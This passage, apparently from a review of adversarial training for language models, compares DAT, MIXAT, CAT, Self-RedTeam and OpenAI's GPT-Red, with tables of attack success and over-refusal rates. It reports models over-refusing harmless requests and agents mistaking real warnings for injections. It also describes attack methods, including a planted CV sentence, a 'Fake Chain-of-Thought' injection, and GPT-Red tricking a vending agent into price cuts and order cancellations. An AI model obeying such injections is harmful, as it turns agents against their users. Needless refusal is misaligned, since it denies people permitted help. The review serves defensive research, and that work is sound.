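$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_x\big|q(x\mid t)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid t)\big|$$

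Suppose people ask for a certain harmful answer in three wordings, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The generator produces the first two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and never produces the third. The distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. If the trained model's loss is −2 on the first two wordings and 4 on the third, its average loss is −2 on generated prompts but −0.8 on natural ones. With *M* = 5, the bound on this difference is 2, and the actual difference is 1.2.

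The proof uses the standard fact that if a quantity stays between −*M* and *M*, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most 2*M* times the distance between them. Applying this to each harmful answer and averaging the results gives the bound.

The theorem requires a bounded loss, which DAT's training lacks without cutoffs, and a small τ. Nobody knows how small τ is, because the true probabilities of natural prompts are unknown. The theorem also assumes that harmful answers occur as often in training as in natural text, but the experiments start from a fixed set of targets in HarmBench.

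The filter in step 3 causes a bigger problem. Even if LLaDA's prompts matched natural ones perfectly, keeping only the most effective 1.6% would put the selected prompts at a distance of about 0.98 from the natural ones. The bound would then be almost 2*M*, and a bound of 2*M* holds for any two sets of prompts, whatever generator is used. The theorem gives a reason to generate prompts that resemble natural ones, but the support for DAT as Hu and colleagues ran it comes from the experiments.

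### How well DAT worked

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. Their strongest attack, inpainting, tries 1,024 prompts generated by a diffusion model. The table gives the ASR in per cent on Llama 3 8B. "Repeated requests" means sending the unmodified request 1,000 times, and the last column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

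| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated requests | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MIXAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

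DAT reduced the worst-case attack success rate to 36%, less than half of MIXAT's, while answering about as many harmless requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 18% for DAT, 75% for MIXAT and 93% for CAT.

In the table, the model trained on generated prompts without the embedding attack resisted inpainting but not Best-of-N, while CAT did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two errors are separate. DAT, which uses both generated prompts and the embedding attack, did reasonably well against all five attacks.

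Hu and colleagues then varied the number of generated prompts for each harmful target. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests with one prompt per target and on 22% with 16. It succeeded on 32% against the main DAT model, which also used 16. Results therefore vary between experiments, but this 10-point difference is much smaller than the drop from 54% to 22%.

The quality of the prompts mattered even more. After training on the 16 least effective prompts for each target, inpainting still succeeded 61% of the time, which is worse than after training on a single good prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must be natural language that is likely to lead to harmful answers. A simpler possibility is that the worst prompts taught the model little because it already resisted them. The program had ranked prompts by how well they worked on the original model. Researchers could separate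 the two explanations by training on unnatural prompts that work as well as the best generated ones.

### Why MIXAT looks strong in one paper and weak in the other

Hu and colleagues tested the released version of MIXAT that trains with GCG suffixes. *MIXAT* reports a worst-case attack success rate of 15% for this version on Llama 3 and 5% on Qwen2.5 14B, but Hu and colleagues later measured 77% and 75%.

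Nearly all of DAT's advantage over MIXAT comes from inpainting, an attack that uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. A worst-case attack success rate (ASR) can't be lower than the highest rate of any single attack or higher than the sum of all the rates. Without inpainting, the worst-case ASR on Llama 3 would therefore be between 4% and 10% for MIXAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT. On Qwen2.5, it would be between 5% and 7% for MIXAT and between 5% and 8% for DAT.

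Inpainting is still a fair test, because the harmful requests came from a different collection and real attackers could use such prompts. Hu and colleagues also found that inpainting prompts prepared for one model worked on others much more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did, which supports their claim that the prompts exploit a weakness the models share. But DAT trains on this type of attack, so its 36% measures how well it resists new examples of that type, while MIXAT's 77% measures how well it resists a type it was not trained on.

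The tests in *MIXAT* have a similar bias. They include PAP, which supplied the training prompts, and two other attacks in which a language model rewrites the request. CAT did worst against these three attacks. PAP alone does not explain MIXAT's lead, though, because PAIR, one of the other two, succeeded on 70% of requests against the CAT version of Llama 3 and only 2.5% against the MIXAT version.

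Even attacks with the same name differed between the papers. PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests against the original Llama 3 in one set of tests and on 30% in the other. *MIXAT* ran PAIR as 20 parallel searches of three steps each, while Hu and colleagues ran it as one search of 20 steps. The papers also used different requests and judges.

The number of attempts also affects these comparisons. If each of 1,024 prompts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one will work about 64% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The study's attack could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with very random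 sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

Extra attempts alone cannot explain inpainting's success. Best-of-N and repeating the request had about as many attempts but succeeded on no more than 2% of requests against the MIXAT and DAT versions of Llama 3. PAIR had only 20 steps, so comparing it with inpainting is less fair.

How often a trained model fails also depends on which harmful requests are tested. On the 40 requests in its main tests, MIXAT's Zephyr model resisted every attack except GCG and human-written jailbreaks. On a set of 240 requests, at least one of five methods (unmodified requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN) succeeded on 6.7%. The difference between request sets was much larger for R2D2. PAIR succeeded against it on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from XSTest, although the XSTest requests are mostly easier to refuse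 when asked directly.

The same method can look almost perfect when tested against a narrow set of attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which left out PAIR and TAP, MIXAT's average ASR was 1.25% on Zephyr and about 3.1% on Llama 3. A worst-case figure is more demanding, but it is still a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because adding another attack can raise it but not lower it. Neither *MIXAT* nor Hu and colleagues included changes of tense or language among their attacks, so it is unknown how well either method handles the simple rewordings that first revealed the problem.

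## What does the model lose in exchange for robustness?

MIXAT and DAT made models much harder to attack, but training a model to refuse more requests of every kind would also do that. The value of the robustness therefore depends on what the model lost. Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce a model's knowledge and reasoning, the quality of its conversation, and its willingness to answer harmless requests. Most studies find a small loss of knowledge and a large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

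### Three separate losses

*MIXAT* reports MMLU, XSTest and MT-Bench scores for six models. MMLU tests knowledge, and XSTest tests willingness to answer harmless requests. MT-Bench tests conversation by having another language model grade the model's answers to open-ended questions. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, CAT and MIXAT, in that order.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest |
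|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2 / 54.5 / 55.8 | 61.4 / 53.7 / 54.3 | 98.8 / 50.0 / 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.5 / 52.8 / 52.8 | 60.0 / 54.9 / 52.1 | 99.2 / 68.8 / 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8 / 58.0 / 59.1 | 73.3 / 65.7 / 55.6 | 98.0 / 48.4 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 / 61.5 / 63.4 | 75.3 / 68.1 / 62.4 | 94.4 / 73.2 / 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.7 / 76.5 / 75.6 | 85.3 / 71.8 / 62.3 | 99.2 / 52.4 / 40.4 |
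| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.1 / 79.7 / 80.7 | 85.4 / 72.4 / 70.3 | 98.8 / 42.0 / 47.2 |

No MMLU score fell by as much as three percentage points, and all six MIXAT models did slightly better than the originals on ARC-Easy, the school science test. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that CAT reduced MMLU scores only slightly, by at most 3.6 points. But in their tests, CAT lowered Gemma 2B's ARC-Easy score from 71.4% to 60.5%, and in the *MIXAT* tests, LAT harmed Zephyr even more.

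MT-Bench scores fell by 5 to 23 points, more likely because of the utility loss than because of refusals. A version of Llama 3 trained only on PAP's rewritten prompts still answered 84.4% of XSTest's requests, but its MT-Bench score fell from 73.3% to 58.6%. The utility loss trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example conversations, which makes the model worse if they are worse than the answers it would have given. Zephyr scored 54.4% after LAT with this utility loss and 62.1% after LAT with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the version with the penalty was also much easier to attack.

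The AlpacaEval win rates that Fu and Wang measured against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, also fell after CAT. Mistral's answers were usually better than Davinci003's before CAT and usually worse afterwards.

Compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest fell by 21 to 59 percentage points after adversarial training. MIXAT's Llama 3 model refused or failed to answer 60% of them, compared with 2% before training.

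### Over-refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines over-refusal as rejecting harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Its example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

The utility loss does little to prevent over-refusal because few ordinary conversations resemble harmful requests. A model can learn to answer questions about cooking and refuse harmful requests without learning where the boundary between harmless and harmful requests lies. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that general-purpose harmless training data can improve some scores and still leave severe over-refusal on requests close in meaning to the harmful training examples.

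Researchers have also looked inside the model for the cause of over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that models' internal representations do not effectively separate harmful requests from harmless requests that resemble them. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are often still among its candidates for the next token, but the model gives the refusal a higher probability.

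Some models also refuse requests that don't sound harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote a test called Harmless, with 40 requests such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The requests are phrased as commands, like the harmful requests used in training. In the *MIXAT* tests, R2D2 answered only 30% of them. Zephyr trained with CAT answered 95% of them, but only 50% of the requests in XSTest, so a high score on one over-refusal test doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

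### How the loss stayed hidden

A chat model takes input in a format called the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Researchers normally use the template when they attack a model, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave it out. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat window and still do well on these tests. Users always get the model with its template, so good results on both the attacks and the benchmarks don't show that the model they use is both robust and capable.

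ARC's scoring can also hide refusals, because it compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95, the correct answer 0.03 and each wrong answer less than 0.01. The model gets the question right on ARC, although a user would almost certainly get a refusal.

R2D2's measured loss on MMLU depends heavily on whether the template is used. Without the template, R2D2 scored 56.1%, 0.1 points below Zephyr's 56.2%. With it, R2D2 scored 47.8%, 7.8 points below Zephyr's 55.6%. Not every model showed a similar loss with the template. MIXAT's Zephyr model scored 55.9%, slightly more than the original Zephyr.

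Xhonneux and colleagues asked each model 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format. R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr trained on altered embeddings refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. This test understates the problem, since R2D2 refused about 5% of the exam questions, which rarely take the form of a command, but most of the requests in the Harmless dataset.

The difference in phrasing explains much of R2D2's behaviour. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with the model, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" They saw the same tendency in their own models. The harmful training requests were nearly all commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse commands. This may also be why R2D2 did fairly well on MT-Bench, which uses the chat template but phrases its questions differently.

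A politely worded harmful request could get past R2D2 in the same way, but the measured effect was modest. When the team rephrased HarmBench's requests politely, R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them, compared with 52.5% for the original Zephyr. R2D2 had therefore learned something about harmful content as well as sentence style. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic judge missed some harmful answers.

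### Comparing compliance scores

Compliance scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when the test has the same name. The original Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of XSTest's requests according to *MIXAT*, but 66.0% according to Hu and colleagues. The version trained with MIXAT and GCG scored almost the same in both papers, 47.6% and 45.6%. The same training therefore appears to have lowered the score by 50 points in one paper and 20 in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. The scores can still show which of two models in the same paper refuses more.

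Within their own tests, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern of losses as *MIXAT*. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Training | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 66.0 | 63.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 46.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 46.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 74.8 | 78.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 54.4 | 78.7 | 85.6 |
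| Qwen2.5 14B | MIXAT with GCG | 38.8 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 46.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

On Llama 3, DAT lowered scores no more than CAT did on any of these tests and gave much better protection. On Qwen2.5, it lowered compliance by eight points more than CAT did and also reduced the ARC-Easy score.

Llama 3 with circuit breakers scored 67.2% on XSTest, which seems to show no loss at all, but the training data included XSTest. The score therefore doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests it has not seen.

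### Setting the balance

Most methods have settings that trade off robustness against usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues varied two of these settings in CAPO by training seven versions of Gemma 2B with different values of ε, the size of the attack, and β, which sets how strongly the model should prefer refusing. They measured robustness by GCG's final loss, which is high when GCG fails to make the harmful text likely.

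A smaller β sets a higher target for the preference. With β close to zero, GCG's loss was 6.1, but the MMLU score was about 25%, no better than guessing. With β at 0.5, GCG's loss was only 0.8 and the MMLU score was 38%, close to the original model's 38.9%.

Changing ε had an even larger effect. At one extreme, GCG's loss was 14.9 and the MMLU score was zero, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. At the other, GCG's loss was close to zero and the MMLU score was about 39%. The paper is inconsistent about which extreme had the larger ε. Its main text links larger attacks to more robust but less useful models, which agrees with Fu and Wang's results on Vicuna.

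Scaling the added weights after training, a way to correct badly chosen settings, also changes the balance. If *W*₀ is an original weight matrix, *AB* is the change that training made to it and λ is the scaling constant, the model uses

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, setting λ to 0.5 keeps half the increase and gives 0.54. *MIXAT* tested λ from 0 to 1.5 on two Zephyr models, one trained with MIXAT and one with CAT. As λ rose, attacks lost effectiveness faster on the MIXAT model, which was about as useful as the CAT model, or more useful, at every value.

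*Please refuse to answer me!* presents AdaCD, a method that requires no training. While the model is writing, AdaCD raises or lowers the probability of tokens that begin a refusal, depending on the request. Across five sets of test prompts, it reduced refusals of harmless requests that resemble malicious ones by 10.35% on average and increased refusals of malicious requests by 0.13%. Unlike a change to the weights, AdaCD has to run every time the model answers.

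Any method can gain robustness by refusing more, so a fair comparison covers a range of settings for each method. Hu and colleagues did this on Llama 3 by varying the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps. They plotted XSTest compliance against the share of requests on which the inpainting attack failed. DAT was more robust than CAT and MIXAT at similar levels of compliance. Even when it answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was as robust as the earlier methods. However, the comparison favours DAT because DAT trains on the kind of prompts that inpainting uses. A curve based on the worst case over several attacks would be better evidence.

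### Why some loss might be unavoidable

Two results from research on classifiers suggest that no training method can avoid the trade-off entirely. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

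A single weak feature is almost useless to a classifier, but many weak features together are very informative. With 10,000 weak features and η at 0.03, their average is usually close to 0.03 or −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around either value. A classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. The same change is too small to reverse the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

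The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs, and the strong feature is right with probability *p*, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* at 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. To see why, consider inputs where the strong feature points to one label and the weak features to the other:

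1. Among ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. To be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, the classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases.
2. The attacker reverses the weak features, so they now disagree with a correct strong feature on 95% of inputs.
3. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. It still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which gives 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

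A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, and more training data can't recover the loss.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

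The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right without an attack but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to reverse the answer.

In their example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. If ε is 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that knows the strips makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but a change of 0.1 can move any input into a neighbouring strip, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without the attack. It is the most robust classifier for this task, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

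Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose a point between these extremes:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{X'}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* gives a positive or negative score, *Y* is the correct label and *X*′ is the attacked input. The loss φ is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs, and the second rewards giving the same answer under attack, whether or not that answer is correct. In the example with strips, a very large λ leads to the accurate classifier and a very small λ leads to the constant classifier.

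### Do these limits apply to language models?

Both examples assume that no classifier can be accurate and robust at once. In the strip example, this is because inputs with opposite labels lie within the attacker's reach of each other. If empty gaps wider than 2ε separated the strips, a classifier could place its boundaries in the gaps and make no errors, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may be both accurate and robust on real tasks, but argue that a trained network may still depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when robust training prevents it from using them.

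Better training may also reduce the loss of accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with extra inputs labelled by an ordinarily trained network. The robust network learns both to match those labels and to resist attacks. The KL penalty does something similar for language models by keeping their answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training made digit classifiers more accurate when there were few training images, though the benefit disappeared as the number grew.

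Neither theorem applies directly to chatbots, which write open-ended text and face attacks that can change the whole prompt. The argument from overlapping labels also doesn't explain CAT's effect on a model. The original version of CAT shifts the embeddings of harmful requests only a short distance, and the shifted embeddings generally match no real text, so the training never directly requires the model to refuse a harmless request. The model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones because it overgeneralizes from its training, which better training data could in principle correct.

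Some loss may also be unavoidable because an honest security researcher and an attacker can send exactly the same message, and a model that receives only the message has to treat them alike. But this can't explain why a model refuses requests that any reader would recognise as harmless, such as most of those in XSTest.

In experiments on language models, changing a method's settings to increase robustness usually makes the model less useful. Better training data can improve this trade-off. When Hu and colleagues trained on more generated prompts per harmful target, their models resisted inpainting much better, while compliance with harmless requests on XSTest stayed at about 40%.

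The evidence that larger models lose less is weaker. After MIXAT training, Qwen2.5 32B was more robust than the 14B version and lost less on all three tests in the first table. But its advantage in XSTest compliance was only seven points, and changing only the random seed shifted the compliance of MIXAT's Zephyr models by up to 26 points.

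## What changes when the attacker is itself a trained model?

Most of the attacks used in training so far follow a fixed procedure. GCG swaps tokens the same way every time, and PAP uses the same 40 persuasion strategies even if the model has learned to resist them. A trained attacker is a language model that improves as it learns which attempts succeed. Much of the work on trained attackers concerns prompt injection, where the defending model has to resist the attack and still finish its user's task.

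### Training on hand-written injections

Earlier training defences against prompt injection used attacks that people had written or assembled from templates. He and colleagues describe three. StruQ trains the model to respond to contaminated data as it would to clean data. In the CV example, the training program records a summary of the clean CV, then trains the model to write the same summary when the CV contains the planted sentence. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign use preference training, in which the model learns to favour an answer that serves the user over one that obeys the injection.

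This training works well against ready-made attacks. On agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign cut the average ASR of five such attacks from 13.5% to 0.8%. It helped much less against a genetic search, which keeps a pool of injections and repeatedly alters them in response to the agent's behaviour. The search succeeded on 7 of 40 tasks without the defence and 5 with it. With the defence, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. People can't write enough varied injections to cover everything such a search might find, so developers train models to write them.

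### How an attacker learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs. The model tries something, a program gives the result a score called a reward, and the update makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the attacker writes several injections for the same task. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for injection *i*, and μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation, the update depends on

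$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the attacker writes six injections and two of them work, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so *A* is 1.41 for the two that worked and −0.71 for the other four. The update makes the successful injections more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all six fail, every reward equals the average, so that task gives the attacker no training signal.

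This approach suits agents because they alternate between writing text and calling tools, such as an email program, and no gradient passes through the tools. Reinforcement learning needs only a signal of whether the agent carried out the injected task. One trained attacker can also write thousands of injections for different tasks. A search such as TAP starts over for each task and may run the agent about 250 times.

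The defender can learn in the same way. Let *u* be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let *a* be 1 if it carries out the injected task. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{def}}=u\,(1-a)$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it summarises the CV properly without falsely ranking the candidate first. It earns nothing if it adds the false ranking to its summary or refuses to read the CV.

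A developer can train the attacker against a frozen defender, collect the successful attacks, and then train the defender on them. In self-play, both models train at the same time, so each must adapt to the other's latest behaviour.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied self-play to jailbreaks. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender:

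1. The attacker receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless but similar in form to a harmful one.
2. It rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay innocent.
3. The defender responds to the rewritten request.
4. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labels the request as harmful or harmless. It also judges whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
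5. The program computes the rewards for both roles and updates the model.

Each role also writes private reasoning that the other does not receive. The defender gains points for a harmless response, for refusing a harmful request and for answering a harmless one, and loses points for the opposites. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each judgement is worth one point, the scores are:

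| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything fails to earn two points on every harmless request. The attacker is rewarded for those refusals, so training pushes it to find harmless requests that the defender wrongly rejects. CAT's utility loss does not train the model on requests found this way. A further reward encourages the attacker to keep the original intent of each request, so that the defender continues to receive both harmful and harmless requests.

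### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about a simpler game. The attacker chooses a prompt *y*<sub>A</sub>, the defender gives a response *y*<sub>D</sub>, and a reward model scores the pair from −1 to 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>D</sub> are the two players' strategies. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender's response to any prompt at such an equilibrium scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal always scores exactly zero.

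The guarantee holds because neither player can do better at equilibrium by changing only its own strategy. The defender could score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If its response to some prompt scored −0.4 on average, the attacker could lower the defender's overall average to −0.4 by sending that prompt every time. The attacker would gain from this change, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

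The theorem applies to every possible prompt, including kinds that never appeared in training, which is much more than the min-max objective guarantees for a limited set *S*. But it has several limits:

- "Safe" means safe according to the reward model. If that model overlooks a type of harm, the guarantee does too.
- For a defender that responds partly at random, the argument limits only the average score, so some responses to a prompt could still be harmful.
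- Training may never reach an equilibrium, as in the earlier game with two numbers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one is difficult in practice.
- The actual training differs from the game in the theorem. The attacker has to rewrite given requests and earns extra rewards that do not come at the defender's expense. Both roles also share the same weights, so an update for one can change the other.

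The theorem therefore gives a reason to train both sides, but the evidence that the trained models are safer comes from tests.

### How well self-play worked

The table shows results, in per cent, before and after training with Self-RedTeam. The first attack column is for disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the plain requests for training. X-Teaming is an attack that plans a conversation over several turns.

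| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | – | – | – | 92.4 → 94.9 |

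All four models became harder to attack and answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless requests, whereas MIXAT left Qwen2.5 14B refusing most of them. This is good evidence that training on harmless requests that look harmful prevents much of the over-refusal. But the protection is only moderate. X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time, perhaps because the training contained only single-turn attacks. The headline improvement of up to 95% is a relative reduction in the success rate of plain harmful requests, which rarely worked to begin with. On Llama, that rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

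The models also improved in tests with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which used judges other than WildGuard. This suggests that they probably didn't just learn to score well on WildGuard, the classifier used in training, without becoming safer.

To measure the benefit of a changing attacker, the team trained other defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. On Qwen2.5 14B, disguised WildJailbreak requests succeeded 50.5% of the time against these defenders, compared with 37.2% against those trained by self-play. On a set of human-written jailbreaks, the rates were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. A changing attacker helped against some attacks, but training on fixed ones already gave much of the protection.

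Both of these versions also trained on the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. Without those answers, self-play reduced Qwen2.5 14B's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o from 36.9% to 21.0%. With them, the win rate was 38.1%, but the disguised requests succeeded more often (37.2%, compared with 27.2% without them). Llama's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4% even with these answers.

The private reasoning mattered more on Llama. Without it, the trained model complied with 52.8% of harmless WildJailbreak requests that look harmful, instead of 93.6%.

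The team also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. It ended up using one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, often rewriting quite different requests as variations on a disinformation campaign. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The narrowing against the fixed defender is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a trained attacker repeats a few successful tricks in new words. A fixed defender never learns to resist those tricks, so the attacker gains little by trying others.

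### GPT-Red: self-play on a large scale

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger use of self-play, this time against prompt injection. GPT-Red is an attacker model that trains against a varied group of defenders as they train. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders receive one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body, part of a file or the output of a tool, and what counts as success.

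Training GPT-Red used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call it the largest documented training run for language model safety. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that users cannot access its attacking skill. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, trains that skill into the model that will answer users.

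Before using GPT-Red to train a new model, OpenAI tested how well it attacked existing ones:

- It had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from the training ones. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the people in 13%. These figures count scenarios and not individual attempts, so they also depend on how many attempts each side made.
- GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.
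- In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded in more cases and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 did when simply instructed to attack. This suggests that its advantage comes from the training and not just from a capable underlying model.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which reach the model through the chat rather than through a document or tool. An earlier version of GPT-Red had found a type of direct injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities, and that over-refusal tests gave no sign that it resisted attacks by refusing legitimate requests.

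The 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker used in training. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-Red had finished its own training before it attacked GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might find other weaknesses. In the rerun of R2D2, newly generated GCG attacks worked far more often than old ones.

The rate is also an average over individual attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts would work about 39% of the time. Successive GPT models differ in more than their adversarial training, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

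Indirect injections, which reach an agent through external content, remain more successful than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher failure rates for GPT-5.6 on indirect injection tests. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rates that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

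*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese-language news report by 鲍, gives figures from the October system card for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In tests of whether a model follows more trusted instructions over less trusted ones, Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks and Luna 99.79%. Against indirect injections, Sol resisted 97.13% and Luna 95.80%. Sol therefore failed on about one indirect injection in 35, which is still a considerable risk for an agent that reads many untrusted documents. These tests also used the GPT-Red method, so they may not show how the models would do against a different attacker.

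The same system card mentions a possible side effect. In tests of whether models respect warnings and restrictions, the models sometimes mistook an obstacle for a prompt injection. An agent that has learned to ignore injected instructions might also ignore a genuine warning, but these tests don't show that adversarial training caused the mistakes.

### When a more successful attacker trains a weaker defender

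*PIPETTE* tested whether the attacker that breaks the most tasks provides the best training data, using two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacker started as a copy of the target model and learned to attack a frozen version of it on 560 agent tasks. The researchers collected every successful injection and used the collections to train defenders.

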